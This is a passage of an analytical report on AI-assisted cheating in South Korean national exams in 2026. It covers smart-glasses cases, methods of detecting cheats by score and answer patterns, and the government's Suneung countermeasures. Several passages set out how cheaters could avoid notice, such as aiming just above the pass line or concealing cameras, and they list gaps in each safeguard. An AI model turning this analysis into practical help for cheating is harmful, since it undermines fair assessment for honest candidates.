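The most realistic trial used smart glasses. A reporter tapped the frame to photograph a question, and about ten seconds later the answer, a green "2", appeared on the lens. *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득* (채, 2026) reports that the mathematics paper took 15 minutes and the score was 90. Models of the same generation score higher when given clean files, but 90 would still be a very good score for most students.

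### The jump in high accounting scores

Hwang's office tested the models partly because of an odd jump in first-stage accounting scores on the tax exam. Only one candidate scored 90 or more in 2024 and two did in 2025, but 66 did in 2026, although fewer people sat the exam. In tax law, one candidate scored 90 or more in 2024, none in 2025 and one in 2026. Hwang argued that the rise in accounting was hard to dismiss as coincidence, because models had just become able to get full marks in accounting but could not do so in tax law without looking up statutes.

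This is suggestive, but Han was the only candidate who scored 100, while all three Claude models released between February and the exam did. If dozens of people had copied every answer from models this good, more of them should have had perfect scores. Any cheaters may have used weaker models, copied only some answers or made mistakes on purpose. Or the paper may have been easier than in 2025.

One way to check would be to compare the full range of marks with those from earlier years. An easier paper should raise marks for ordinary candidates as well as the best ones, whereas a small group of cheats would raise the top marks and leave the middle almost unchanged. 박 cautions that nobody has confirmed that AI cheating caused the rise.

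### Cheats who aim just above the pass line

Someone who wants only to pass needs much less help than Han took. A candidate who would average 55 in the first stage without cheating needs eight more correct answers out of 160 to pass with an average of 60, provided no subject is under 40, so eight photographs could be enough. The result would look like that of a candidate who had studied a little harder, and no test for extreme scores would detect it.

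The same goes for the Suneung. The hardest mathematics questions are worth four points each, so a student who gets help with three of them can go from 80 to 92, but thousands of honest students also get marks like these.

This also means that cheaters caught through their scores are probably not typical. They took too much help, and Han's case is very weak evidence of how many others took less.

### Comparing answers and testing again

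A candidate's wrong answers can be better evidence of cheating than the total score. If two candidates make the same unusual mistakes, one may have copied from the other, or both may have used the same source. Investigators could also compare a candidate's mistakes with an AI model's.

Opus 4.7, working from the exam paper alone, got 11 tax law questions wrong. If a candidate missed the same 11, and the four wrong options on each question were equally tempting, the chance of picking the model's wrong option every time by accident would be one in 4¹¹, or about one in 4.2 million. In practice, exam writers include wrong options that many people fall for, so the comparison has to allow for how often other candidates chose each one.

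The method works poorly on a very good model, which makes almost no mistakes to compare. Han got only one question wrong in the first stage, and one shared mistake would prove nothing. Models also don't always give the same answers twice, so investigators would have to run several models many times. The more comparisons they make, the more matches they will find by chance. Comparing all 16,856 candidates with one another gives about 142 million pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up roughly 142 times.

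Investigators can also look for candidates who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, because AI tools sometimes fail where people don't. In Jung's test, Perplexity left two questions unanswered because it could not read a chart and a graph. But a candidate can remove this clue by answering the easy questions unaided and using the camera only for the hard ones.

A supervised retest would be more direct. Someone who really has a 95 percent chance of answering each tax law question correctly would get fewer than 34 out of 40 right only about once in 300 attempts. A score of 15 on a new paper of similar difficulty would be very hard to explain by bad luck.

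However, forgetting might explain a poor retest result. Han's first stage was almost seven months before the confession, and candidates cram an enormous amount of detail that they have no reason to remember afterwards. Nerves could also lower the score, with investigators watching and a licence at stake. A retest within days of the results would be much fairer than one after months of rumours. A good result would do much to clear an honest candidate, while a bad one would be a reason to look for devices, messages and other evidence of what happened in the exam room.

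## Which other exams came under suspicion?

Suspicion spread to the law school entrance exam (LEET), civil service exams, university essay tests, recruitment tests and all 528 national qualification categories that HRDK tests. By early December there was plenty of evidence that people had worn or carried banned devices in these exams, but very little that they had got answers from AI. Han's admission about the accountant exam appears to be the only one from an identified person.

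In the table, "confessed" means that an identified person admits getting answers from AI. "Caught with a device" means that supervisors found a banned device, whether or not its owner used it to cheat. "Rumour" means an unconfirmed anonymous claim.

| Exam | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountant, first stage | Han says he used the same method as in the tax exam | Confessed |
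| HRDK licensing exams, 2026 | HRDK counted 12 smart-glasses cases by 16 November | Caught with a device (one person left before a check); police have or will get nine cases |
| LEET, Suwon, 19 July | A woman admits wearing smart glasses but denies cheating | Caught with a device; under investigation |
| LEET, perfect scorer | Police are examining suspicions about someone who has since died | Under investigation |
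| University essay tests, October | Two applicants wore smart glasses | Caught with a device |
| Korea Exchange recruitment test, first half of 2026 | Smart glasses turned up in the exam | Caught with a device |
| National civil service exams, 2026 | Eight people had banned devices | Caught with a device |
| Local civil service exam, 31 October | One person used a calculator and another kept a phone on the desk | Caught with a device; no link to AI |
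| Security instructor exam, 21 November | Six people broke the device rules | Caught with a device |
| Various | 19 online posts confessed to cheating or announced it | Rumour; police are checking |
| Civil service, grade 9 | An anonymous commenter claimed to have passed with a device | Rumour |

### Smart glasses in licensing exams

On 16 November HRDK said it had found 12 cases of cheating with smart glasses in its 2026 exams, twice as many as the press had previously reported. The exams included those for estate agents and several kinds of engineer.

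전자신문's *“AI 안경이죠?” 감독관이 묻자, 도망친 수험생…경찰 수사 의뢰* (2026) describes four of the cases. In Seoul and Ulsan, supervisors caught candidates writing answers with the glasses on, and HRDK referred both to the police. In Incheon, a candidate in the estate agent exam kept touching a pair of glasses. HRDK treated this as cheating but did not go to the police, because nobody had seen the candidate write answers with them. In Busan, a candidate refused to let a supervisor check a suspicious pair and walked out. HRDK cancelled that person's exam and planned to refer the case to the police, but it is unclear what kind of glasses they were because the supervisor could not check them.

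HRDK calls all of these cases cheating with smart glasses, but the public details mostly show only that people wore them. Even in the Seoul case, a gas engineer exam on 25 October, HRDK has not said what model the candidate wore or how any outside information reached the candidate, according to 위키트리's *AI 안경 쓰고 있었다...또 다른 국가 자격증 시험에서 '부정행위'* (2026). The candidate may well have been getting answers from AI. Evidence of that would be on the glasses or a connected phone, which is presumably why HRDK wanted the police involved.

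Five cases dated from May and June, and supervisors seem to have found them largely by luck. Kim Tae-sun, a Democratic Party lawmaker, told a parliamentary hearing on 23 October that the supervisors had noticed a light on the smart glasses or heard a sound from them. Kim added that metal detectors and radio detectors had failed to find such glasses even in drills, according to 이 (2026), in *AI 스마트 안경 부정행위 논란에... “국가자격시험에 별도의 ‘AI 감독관’ 만들겠다*. If this is right, people whose glasses gave off no light or sound had a good chance of going undetected.

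### The LEET cases

Police in Suwon booked a woman in her twenties, without detaining her, on suspicion of obstructing the LEET by deception. She had worn smart glasses at a high school where the exam was held on 19 July. She told police that she had not known the glasses were banned and had not used them to answer questions, according to 윤 (2026), *LEET 시험서 스마트안경 착용한 20대 입건*.

Her account is possible, since some people wear smart glasses with prescription lenses every day and the warnings about them were still fairly new in July. Police could test her account by looking for photos of exam pages or exchanges with an AI service from that morning.

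The other case concerns a person who got a perfect score in the LEET and has since died. Police said on 23 November that they were investigating whether the person had cheated, according to 안 (2026), in *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*. They had not announced any finding. AI models can get nearly full marks on the LEET, but this is no evidence that a particular candidate used one.

According to The Korea Daily's *AI Cheating* (2026), online communities searched for people whose scores had risen unusually fast, and some high scorers offered to retake tests under live observation to clear themselves.

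### Essay tests and recruitment tests

Two applicants to universities in Seoul were caught in October, and their cases are more incriminating than most because both had apparently planned how to get past the checks. Supervisors at Yonsei University check every pair of glasses before the exam starts. On 10 October, an applicant taking the mathematics essay test wore ordinary glasses for the check, then swapped them for a pair with a camera and battery. A supervisor noticed that the glasses looked different, and the applicant admitted wearing smart glasses, according to 박 (2026), in *시험 시작하면 바꿔치기"…대입 논술 '스마트안경' 착용자에 시립대 '응시 3년 금지'*.

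A week earlier, an applicant at the University of Seoul had also worn ordinary glasses while staff checked admission tickets, but a supervisor later saw the applicant in smart glasses. The university removed the applicant and banned them from its exams for three years. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for changing into smart glasses after an inspection, though someone who owns no other glasses might wear them to an exam by mistake. Changing glasses does not prove that either applicant received an answer from AI.

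In the first half of the year, smart glasses also turned up in a recruitment test at the Korea Exchange, which runs the stock market, according to 이데일리's *국가시험 AI 부정행위 총 12건…고득점자 전수조사 대상* (2026). By November, supervisors at public institutions' recruitment exams were checking candidates' glasses but found miniature cameras hard to spot by eye, according to 뉴스핌's *"AI 안경 막아라"…공공기관 공채시험 대책 '비상'* (2026).

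### Civil service exams

The personnel ministry runs the national civil service exams, and the interior ministry oversees the local ones. On 17 November they said they had found no AI cheating in the 2026 exams, according to *AI로 9급 합격했다” 공무원시험 부정 합격 자백글까지... 정부 입장은?* (이, 2026). In the local exam of 31 October, one candidate used an electronic calculator, and another left a phone on the desk instead of handing it in. Officials cancelled both candidates' exams but found no connection with AI.

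In the national exams, supervisors caught eight people with banned devices in 2026, the most in five years. The earlier totals were six in 2022, four in 2023, two in 2024 and five in 2025 (김, 2026, *휴대전화에 블루투스 이어폰까지… 공무원 시험 금지기기 적발 5년 새 최다*). This is weak evidence of a trend. The previous four years averaged 4.25 cases, and at that rate chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in 15. Supervisors may also have been more alert in 2026, when the personnel ministry began asking candidates in one June exam to take off their glasses and show them to a supervisor.

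A commenter under Han's confession video claimed to have used an electronic device to pass the exam for grade 9, the entry level of the civil service, and to have lent the device to three acquaintances who also passed. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the comment or whether any of it is true. Headlines described it as a confession of passing with AI, but the quoted comment mentions only a device. Other candidates have blamed AI for a rise in the pass mark, but easier questions or stronger competition could equally explain it.

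In mid-November, the two ministries had no plans for a general inquiry into past exams. The personnel ministry preferred to look into individual suspicions as they arose. On 3 December it launched a task force with other ministries, which is expected to do work that includes handling tip-offs and analysing unusual scores, according to 세계일보's *정부, ‘국가공무원 시험 AI 부정행위’ 막는다…관계 부처 협의체 가동* (2026).

### The 19 online posts

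By 23 November, police were checking 19 online posts in which people confessed to cheating or said they would cheat. The posts are unverified until police connect them to a candidate and an exam. An anonymous confession may be a joke or a boast, and confessing was an easy way to get attention in the week after Han's video. A post announcing a plan to cheat is even weaker evidence, since the writer may never have gone through with it.

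Some may be true, and a post with details that only a cheat would know could lead police to devices or accomplices. But it would be a mistake to count all 19 as cases of cheating.

### The inquiry into 528 qualifications

The presidential office ordered an inquiry on 15 November, a few hours after Han confessed. The inquiry, run by the labour ministry and HRDK, covers the exams HRDK held in 2026 for 491 technical qualifications, such as engineers' licences, and 37 professional ones. It doesn't cover the accountant exam, the LEET or the civil service exams, because other bodies run them.

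The investigators planned to start with results that resemble Han's. According to 파이낸셜뉴스's *국가자격시험 평균 이상 초고득점자, 조사·제보 대상 오른다* (2026), they would look for:

- scores far above the average of the past three years;
- large gaps between one rank and the next;
- unusual changes in the proportion of candidates who pass;
- large differences between one person's marks in different subjects.

They would also consider online accusations and tip-offs, and HRDK was to open a reporting centre for these. Experts would then re-read the suspects' answers from both stages, and HRDK would refer serious cases to the police.

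The government also planned to analyse suspected candidates' communication records from the day of the exam. This seems more promising than re-reading answers, because Han's method needed a connection in the exam room. A phone that exchanged data every few minutes during an exam would be suspicious. But a phone forgotten in a bag also connects to the network, and a candidate could cheat using a phone registered to somebody else.

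The bigger weakness is that investigators mostly choose whom to examine by score, which can put honest high scorers under suspicion and miss cheats who aim just above the pass line. Kim Joong-baeck, a sociologist at Kyung Hee University, expected many legal and practical obstacles before an inquiry into past exams could lead to formal penalties, and thought the government should concentrate on future exams. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) also raised the difficulty of proving misconduct without penalising honest candidates.

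The inquiry seems to have produced no public results by 4 December. Two and a half weeks was very little time for an inquiry of its size. The labour ministry and HRDK had promised a full plan against cheating by the end of the year, but had not set the same deadline for the inquiry's findings.

### What HRDK had in place

HRDK's president, Lee Byung-hoon, apologised on 15 November for failing to prevent the cheating in the tax exam. HRDK said it was considering more AI inspectors, checks of every candidate's glasses, and radio detectors.

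The AI inspectors had been working for only three weeks. Lee had promised them at the parliamentary hearing on 23 October, and the first 221 started two days later, well after both stages of the tax exam. They walk around the test site looking for suspicious devices and for the small lights or sounds that some smart glasses produce. They also use metal detectors and an app that picks up Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between glasses and a phone. A Bluetooth signal alone cannot show who is cheating, so the inspectors have to investigate further. At small sites, ordinary exam staff do the job alongside their other duties.

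Most of the inspectors come from the same pool as other supervisors, which includes teachers and civil servants, though HRDK has also appointed retired police officers. They need no qualification or experience in AI and get an hour of training, according to 박 (2026), in *'AI 커닝' 방지에 213억…인력 전문성·미완성 탐지기는 과제*. An hour may be enough to learn to recognise a common model of smart glasses, but probably not to learn to find a camera inside a correction tape dispenser.

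HRDK also assigned only 666 inspectors to exams between 25 October and 21 November, or one for every 438 candidates. Each inspector had about 822 candidates to watch in the estate agent exam and 81 in a smaller set of technical exams.

In those four weeks the inspectors caught six people: three with smart glasses, two with smartwatches and one with a tablet. This total is hard to reconcile with an earlier report that they caught five people on 21 November alone. If both counts are right, the inspectors had caught only one person before that day, and at least two of the five had smart glasses. But 전자신문's *시험 중 전화걸자 '벨소리'…'AI 커닝' 논란 후 첫 국가자격시험서 또 부정행위* (2026) describes the five as having switched-on tablets and similar devices. One of the counts may be wrong, or the two may be based on different definitions of being caught by an inspector.

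### HRDK's new checks

The security instructor exam on 21 November was the first national licensing exam after the confession. HRDK collected candidates' phones and rang some of their numbers at random to check whether the phones were off. One rang during the exam, and HRDK cancelled its owner's result. Counting the five people the inspectors caught, there were six device cases, a total that *무작위 전화 걸었더니 시험장서 벨소리 울렸다...‘세무사 파문’ 후 첫 국가시험 6명 적발* (김, 2026) also reports.

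A ringing phone breaks the rule that phones must be switched off, but if supervisors had already collected it, its owner could not have been reading answers from it. The calls work better for enforcing that rule than for catching a determined cheat, who can hand in one phone and keep another whose number HRDK does not know.

The labour ministry's task force held its first meeting on 19 November. The government planned to make HRDK publish the top two scores in each exam as well as the average, according to 이데일리's *수석·차석 점수 공개 의무화…시험 전 무작위로 전화 연결* (2026). If this covers first-stage scores, a result like Han's would become public even if the candidate never posted it. The task force also discussed extending the ban on cheats from three years to ten, according to 이's *국가자격시험 부정행위 땐 응시 제한 3년→10년* (2026). HRDK planned to extend CCTV to the sites it rents, which would give investigators footage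 to check when suspicion arises months later.

Parliament added 21.3 billion won to the labour ministry's 2027 budget for this work:

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| 87,350 AI inspectors | 11 billion won |
| 7,200 radio detectors | 7.2 billion won |
| Two more digital test centres and better exam management | 3.1 billion won |

The budget for inspectors comes to about 126,000 won per inspector, roughly a day's pay, so the figure of 87,350 must count exam assignments rather than full-time staff. HRDK wants an inspector in each exam room instead of a few at each site. This would be a much larger change than the extra training or equipment, because someone watching one room can notice a candidate who keeps touching their glasses.

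The radio detectors cost a million won each, and the Korea Communications Agency, a public body that works on radio and broadcasting, is still developing them. 박 notes that their performance needs testing. The drills that Kim Tae-sun described are a good reason to test them before buying thousands.

A check of all glasses would be easier to introduce, but supervisors would have to repeat it during the exam, because the Yonsei applicant passed such a check and then changed glasses.

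### Why nobody can count the cheats

Adding up the cases does not give the number of people who cheated with AI. Some people appear in more than one count. The gas engineer candidate, for example, is one of HRDK's 12 smart-glasses cases and should also be one of the inspectors' six, since an inspector caught the candidate. The counts also differ in scope, as HRDK's 12 cases concern smart glasses while the personnel ministry's eight concern any banned device. Some of the people counted may not have cheated.

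The number of undetected cheats is much less certain. Inspectors caught six people among 291,891 candidates, or about one in 49,000. If they caught half of those with banned devices, there were 12 such people, but if they caught only one in a hundred, there were 600. Nobody has measured the detection rate, and Han's case suggests it could be very low for well-hidden equipment, since four proctors missed him over two stages.

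The people supervisors catch are also a poor sample of people who cheat. Most of the cases involve smart glasses, but supervisors had spent months learning to look for them, and a lit-up pair on someone's face is easier to see than a camera inside stationery. Glasses may be the usual method, or cheats with better-hidden cameras may almost always escape. The counts would be the same either way.

Newsis's *국가시험 수석까지 만든 'AI 커닝'…"예견된 문제를 못 막은 것"* (2026) reports that one tax exam candidate wrote online that somebody was probably already working as a tax accountant after using AI to pass without standing out. The fear is reasonable, but there is no good way to tell how many people have done this. HRDK could get a rough estimate by sending testers with hidden devices into its exam rooms and counting how many the supervisors catch. Without such tests, a rise in cases in 2027 would be hard to interpret,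 because HRDK plans about 130 times as many inspector assignments as in those four weeks of autumn 2026.

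## How did the government try to keep AI out of the Suneung?

The government tried to keep cameras and phones away from the desks, asked operators to turn off public Wi-Fi around the test sites, and sent disaster alerts to make hidden phones ring. It did not cut off the mobile networks or search everyone, so a well-hidden device could still have reached an AI service.

The government had four days between Han's confession and the exam. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced most of the measures in an address on 17 November, which *韓총리 "수능 감독 인력 8400여명 추가 배치⋯스마트안경·소지품 전수검사"(종합)* (안 and 서, 2026) reports in detail. The education ministry added a rule on stationery the next day. The alert times in this outline of exam day come from *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown* (Jung, 2026).

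| Time on 19 November | Check |
|---|---|
| 8:10–8:40 a.m. | Proctors inspect glasses, clothes and belongings, and cover buttons |
| 8:30 a.m. | First disaster alert |
| Before English, at 1:10 p.m. | Proctors check everyone again |
| 2:21 p.m. | Second alert, a minute after English ends |
| 2:57 p.m. | Third alert, during Korean history |
| Every period | Proctors look at glasses while people are wearing them |

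### Glasses

Before the first paper, test-takers had to put their glasses on the desk, and a proctor inspected every pair. Bahk (2026) reports in *Gov't seeks to block public Wi-Fi at college entrance test sites* that proctors looked for camera lenses and unusually thick arms, and that each site had at least one person trained to recognise smart glasses. Thick arms are a useful sign because they can hold the battery and electronics.

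The summer's advice was to act on suspicion, which teachers feared would bring complaints. Inspecting every pair has the advantage that the proctor isn't accusing anyone.

The repeated checks also made it riskier to swap glasses after the inspection, as the applicant at Yonsei had done in October. But proctors can see much less of a pair of glasses on someone's face than on a desk, and the newest smart glasses are slim. A proctor who has just learned to recognise one model may well miss another.

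ABC News reports that officials were also debating whether to require manufacturers to build smart devices that flash or make a sound while in use. That would help with future models but not with the glasses people already own.

### Buttons, sleeves and gestures

Proctors put a sticker over every button on a test-taker's clothes at the start of the first period and were to replace any that fell off. The prime minister advised people to avoid clothes with buttons, according to Newsday's *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating* (2026).

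The stickers are a sound idea because tiny cameras are hard to recognise by eye, and a camera behind a sticker cannot photograph the exam paper, whether or not the proctor knows the camera is there. However, the stickers only deal with cameras in buttons.

Test-takers also had to roll up both sleeves, and proctors checked their collars. At Jamsil High School in Seoul, these checks began at 8:10, 세계일보 reports. During the exam, proctors were to watch for certain gestures and for suspicious movements involving sleeves, collars or buttons. Such movements could reveal a hidden camera, because a test-taker has to point it at the page and may have to touch something to operate it.

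However, honest people also tug at their sleeves during an eight-hour exam, so the gesture can justify a closer look but is poor evidence of cheating. The guidance also would have done little against Han's correction tape and calculator.

Proctors had 30 minutes for all of this. Two proctors splitting a room of 28 people would have about two minutes per person, and they also had to check identities and collect phones. Vice education minister Choi Eun-ok thought this was enough time. It probably was enough to look at glasses and sleeves, but not to examine every object that could contain a camera.

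### Phones and bags

Test-takers had to switch off all their electronic devices and hand them in before the first paper. Staff kept the devices in the site's headquarters until the exam was over.

Test-takers had to leave their bags in the corridor. At the press conference after the address, the prime minister explained that they could still fetch books between papers. Staff would also find it easier to hear an alarm from a bag and check for Wi-Fi signals there.

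Moving the bags kept test takers from reaching a forgotten phone during a paper, but not during a break. The government had no practical way to search everyone for a second phone, so it turned to the disaster alerts.

### Only pencils

On 18 November, the day before the exam, the education ministry announced that test-takers could bring only graphite pencils into the room. Until then they could also bring their own black felt-tip pens, correction tape, erasers and pencil lead. *Wi-Fi blocked near test sites, only pencils allowed as gov't guards CSAT* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the test sites would now supply these. The ministry also banned personal pencil sharpeners.

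The ministry wanted to stop people from bringing in cameras or communication devices disguised as stationery. The new rule would have kept Han's correction tape dispenser out of the room, and the existing ban on electronic devices would have kept out his calculator.

This was probably one of the best measures. If nobody may bring correction tape, proctors don't have to tell real dispensers from fake ones, and an ordinary wooden pencil has little room for electronics. Proctors could confiscate anything else they found and have it checked.

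The rule still depended on proctors noticing forbidden items, and it did nothing about devices hidden in clothes. It also came so late that some families had presumably already packed according to the old list. This was a minor problem, because the test sites had replacements and test-takers could leave their own items in their bags.

### Extra supervisors

The government added about 8,400 people to the 75,000 proctors already assigned to the 1,312 sites. About 1,800 of them specialised in smart devices and 6,600 supervised the corridors. On average, each site got one or two specialists and five corridor supervisors.

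The extra staff checked for smart glasses and similar devices, looked for phones that people had not handed in, and monitored unusual signals. There was one specialist for about every 307 people registered for the exam, compared with one AI inspector for every 438 candidates at HRDK that autumn, but a specialist still could not watch one room for long.

The government kept two proctors in each room. It considered four, but decided that this would make test-takers more tense. That is a real drawback, though it is unclear how much stress extra proctors would add compared with the other checks. They might also have helped less than expected, since two in each room had failed to notice Han.

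Training was a bigger problem. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations complained that the government was calling up proctors two days before the exam and training them the next day. Jhoo reports that the federation doubted this would give them the expertise to spot sophisticated cheating. Proctors could call a hotline for help, but they had to notice something suspicious first.

The government also tried to reassure proctors who feared complaints. On the evening of the exam, Choi Eun-ok said it would take full responsibility so that proctors who had done their job would not face complaints or lawsuits (김, 2026, *"삐~" 수능 재난문자에 49명 걸렸다…어떻게 되나*). If proctors believe this, they may be more willing to confront someone next year.

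### Turning off public Wi-Fi

The government asked South Korea's mobile carriers to switch off their Wi-Fi within 100 metres of every test site for the 24 hours up to 6 p.m. on exam day, according to Jhoo. The shutdown covered networks inside the schools and public hotspots nearby. Central and local governments and education offices run some of these networks, so the government had to ask each operator separately.

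Operators mostly did this remotely, by stopping their equipment from broadcasting the network's name so that devices would not detect it. Some cut the equipment's internet connection, and staff switched off older equipment by hand.

With the Wi-Fi shut down, cameras and smart glasses without their own mobile connection need a nearby phone or private router to get online. This makes cheating harder to set up and gives supervisors another device to find. But the shutdown could not affect private routers or phones that share their mobile connection with other devices.

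The shutdown also didn't affect phones' mobile connections, which are fast enough to send a photograph of an exam page, so it was a weak defence by itself. It mainly helped by forcing people to rely on phones, which the government had a better way of finding.

### Listening for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth

Jung reports that extra proctors at every site monitored Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals to find devices that the disaster alerts might miss. Devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth regularly send short radio signals to announce themselves or exchange data. A scanner lists the signals it detects and their strength. A signal usually gets stronger as the proctor approaches the device, so the proctor can follow it to a room and perhaps to a desk.

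Turning off public Wi-Fi may also have helped here, because it left fewer legitimate networks on the list. But signals pass through walls, and a scanner in a school can pick up a neighbour's router, a passing car or a hearing aid.

A scanner can also miss a device that isn't transmitting at that moment. One that scans for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth won't pick up a phone's connection to a mobile mast, which uses different signals. Only two of the people caught were found through signal monitoring. There may have been few such devices, or the scanners may have missed most of them.

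### The disaster alerts

The government sent three disaster alerts on exam day, hoping to hear hidden phones ring. South Korea has three levels of disaster message, and people can block all but the highest, which is normally for emergencies such as large earthquakes or war. It sounds for 10.5 seconds at full volume even on a muted phone, according to The Korea Times' *Additional disaster alert planned during CSAT to catch AI-assisted cheaters* (2026).

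An ordinary text message goes to a particular phone number, but a disaster alert uses cell broadcast, in which a mobile mast sends one message to all the phones in its area at once. The message is marked as an alert of the highest level, so each phone sounds the alarm even if it is muted. Unlike the random calls HRDK made two days later, an alert can therefore expose a phone whose number nobody at the test site knows.

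A phone that is off or disconnected from the mobile network stays silent because it can't receive the alert. But it also can't use that network to send questions to an AI service. Someone who wants to cheat this way has to connect at some point, and an alert at that moment will usually reveal the phone.

The government had announced two days earlier that the first alert would come between 8:25 and 8:30 a.m., before the first paper. An alert at a known time mostly catches people who have forgotten about a phone or haven't followed the news. On the night of 17 November, President Lee Jae Myung said he had ordered officials to consider more alerts, including during the exam (박, 2026, *수능날 ‘위급 재난문자’ 최소 2차례 보낸다…시험 중에도 불시 발송*). The government then planned at least one more, at an undisclosed time.

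Only the third alert rang during a paper. No alert came between 8:30 a.m. and 2:21 p.m., when people took Korean, mathematics and English. The threat of an alert may still have discouraged cheating in those papers, since nobody knew when it would come, but someone who used a phone only during those papers would not have triggered an alarm.

The government had good reason to be careful, because an alarm during the English listening test could have ruined it for everyone, and even ten seconds of noise can break someone's concentration on a hard mathematics question. Korean history was probably the least harmful paper to interrupt, because it doesn't have a standard score or a percentile. In the later alerts, the government told the public that the alarms were a measure against cheating and asked them not to be alarmed.

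Some phones that were switched on did not ring. After the first alert, people across the country said they had received no message or heard no alarm. The interior ministry said old 3G phones, altered devices and phones with poor reception could be exceptions, according to 이데일리's *재난문자 온 지 몰랐다는 반응 속출…"3G 구형·개조 휴대전화 등은 예외"(종합)* (2026). Such phones may be rare among ordinary users, but someone who has spent months preparing to cheat is more likely than most people to have an unusual device.

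The three alerts exposed 49 people, and the alarms came from bags in the corridor as well as from test-takers' bodies, 김 reports. After the first paper, staff were to take those caught by the 8:30 alert to the site's headquarters and check them for tiny cameras and similar devices, according to 박 (2026), in *교육부 "수능 위급재난문자 발송으로 스마트폰 미제출자 22명 적발*. This was sensible, because a ringing phone proved only that someone had brought it and left it on, which a student could do out of forgetfulness.

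The alerts also reached people outside the test sites, setting off an alarm on nearly every phone in a country of about 50 million people. People may take the next real warning less seriously if they associate the sound with an exam. The prime minister said officials had disagreed about the idea but had found no other practical way to detect hidden phones. Choi Eun-ok defended it, saying, "We believe we are in a situation where excessive measures are necessary."

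### Why the government did not jam signals

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that phones use, so they cannot communicate with the mast. In an exam room, this would stop anyone from sending questions out over a mobile network, even from a well-hidden device.

On 16 November, an education ministry official said that the Radio Waves Act does not allow jamming except, as far as the official knew, in matters of national security. According to 파이낸셜뉴스, the official also worried that a jammer strong enough to cover a school could block emergency calls from staff inside and stop neighbours from calling an ambulance, since many schools are right next to houses.

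Reporters asked whether parliament could change the law. The official replied that this needed more thought and that jamming would first require a lot of testing. Three days was not enough time for that testing.

The next day, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave a different reason, saying that blocking communications was impossible with current technology. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since jammers work. More plausibly, the government could not block signals in 1,312 schools without also affecting the streets around them.

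Jamming would also have cut phones off from the network, so they could not have received the disaster alert that the government planned to use to make them ring. It would not have stopped someone from using an AI model that runs on the device itself.

### Why proctors could not search everyone

Supervisors still needed consent to search belongings. The ministry official said that searching bodies or belongings needs a legal basis, and that Suneung proctors had no way to search a student's body. The ministry also had to consider what to do if someone refused.

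The official also objected that searches would take too long, because some sites have more than 500 test-takers and even one minute per person would be a problem. At that rate, one searcher would need over eight hours for 500 people, but 20 searchers could finish in 25 minutes, so extra staff might have solved this part of the problem.

The other objections were harder to answer. The official argued that treating every student as a potential criminal might make the exam fairer but would make it hard for students to take it comfortably. Some test-takers also wear medical devices or disability aids, and a search could force them to explain these to a stranger just before the exam.

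The checks that went ahead were fairly close to a search. Proctors looked at everyone's belongings, and test-takers took off their glasses and rolled up their sleeves when asked. The difference from a search seems to be that test-takers did these things themselves and proctors did not reach into their pockets. It is unclear what would have happened to someone who refused.

### Metal detectors, radio detectors and thermal cameras

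Each site had metal detectors, but staff used them only when something seemed suspicious. They were then to take the test-taker to the site's headquarters to be checked. Choi Eun-ok said students' bags contain lunch boxes, keys and other metal objects, so scanning every bag would set off constant alarms. Staff would then have to open the bags or search people, which would raise the legal problem again.

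Proctors who use metal detectors only on suspicion avoid most of the false alarms, but they never scan a cheater who behaves normally. The detectors can also miss devices with very little metal in them.

Ministry officials told lawmakers that radio detectors, metal detectors and thermal cameras would be difficult to deploy in 2026 but might be available for the next Suneung, Bahk reports. In practice, the Suneung had metal detectors for individual checks and monitoring of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. That monitoring is narrower than a full search for radio signals, which could also pick up transmissions between a phone and a cell tower.

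A thermal camera shows differences in temperature, so it might reveal a warm battery under someone's clothes. It would also produce images of teenagers' bodies. Education ministry official Song Geun-hyeon said deploying these cameras was highly unlikely because of privacy concerns. They would probably not have been very reliable either, since a tiny camera that is on for a few seconds gives off much less heat than a heat pack.

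### Tracing AI use after the exam

Every measure so far is meant to detect a device or odd behavior. Investigators usually need records from the device, the network or the AI company to show that AI supplied the answers.

The government said global technology companies had agreed to cooperate if investigators suspected someone of photographing the exam and asking an AI for answers. Bae explained that AI services normally analyse such images on remote computers, which leaves records. The carriers also promised to hand over access times, locations and other data if lawfully requested.

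Investigators planned to look for unusual scores and then ask the mobile carriers when and where the suspects' phones had connected to AI services. A connection from a test site during the mathematics paper would be strong evidence. A photograph of the paper in the AI company's records would be stronger still, provided investigators could link the account to the test-taker.

Investigators need a suspect first, which is the main limitation. Bae said officials could review the records if they could identify the person. Cheats with ordinary scores may never become suspects, and a model running on a student's own device leaves no record with an AI company. Bae also admitted that the government and the companies had not agreed on every detail.

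A reporter asked why the companies could not stop their models from solving exam questions that day. Bae said it was not easy to adjust a model or build a filter for South Korea alone. The companies would also have had to recognise questions they had never seen, or refuse a lot of ordinary homework. Refusing homework might be reasonable for one day, but every major provider would have had to agree, and people could still have used models outside the companies' control.

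Police cybercrime units also monitored the internet around the clock for posts about cheating. The government considered investigating people who sold or bought tiny cameras and other devices suitable for cheating. Sales records could provide leads, though buying a small camera is weak evidence that someone plans to cheat.

### The president's reward proposal

President Lee proposed considering rewards of 100 million won (about $75,000) or more for people who reported cheating, but the government does not appear to have adopted this before the exam. Jane Han's *Korea's college entrance exam captures global interest again* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to disable public Wi-Fi for exam* both describe the rewards as a proposal. CNA's *Wifi cut, AI-cheat bounties as South Koreans sit key college exam* (2026) reports that South Korea was "offering" the money, which seems to overstate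 what the president had done.

A reward could bring tips from people whom proctors cannot reach, such as a friend who knows about the plan or a seller who supplied the equipment. They might have better evidence than anyone in the exam room. But 100 million won is a strong incentive to accuse a classmate on weak evidence. One Reddit user quoted by Jane Han predicted that "False accusation drama is going to be wild."

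If informants were paid only after investigators confirmed a case, they would have much less incentive to invent one. They could still report nervous gestures in the hope that some turned out to be cheating, and an honest student could still spend the weeks before the results under investigation.

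## What was found on the day of the Suneung?

Supervisors found 111 people breaking the device rules at the Suneung on 19 November, and the education ministry suspected five of them of using a device during the exam. Two of the five have made admissions to police. No published evidence shows that any of the five got an answer from AI.

### How the count grew

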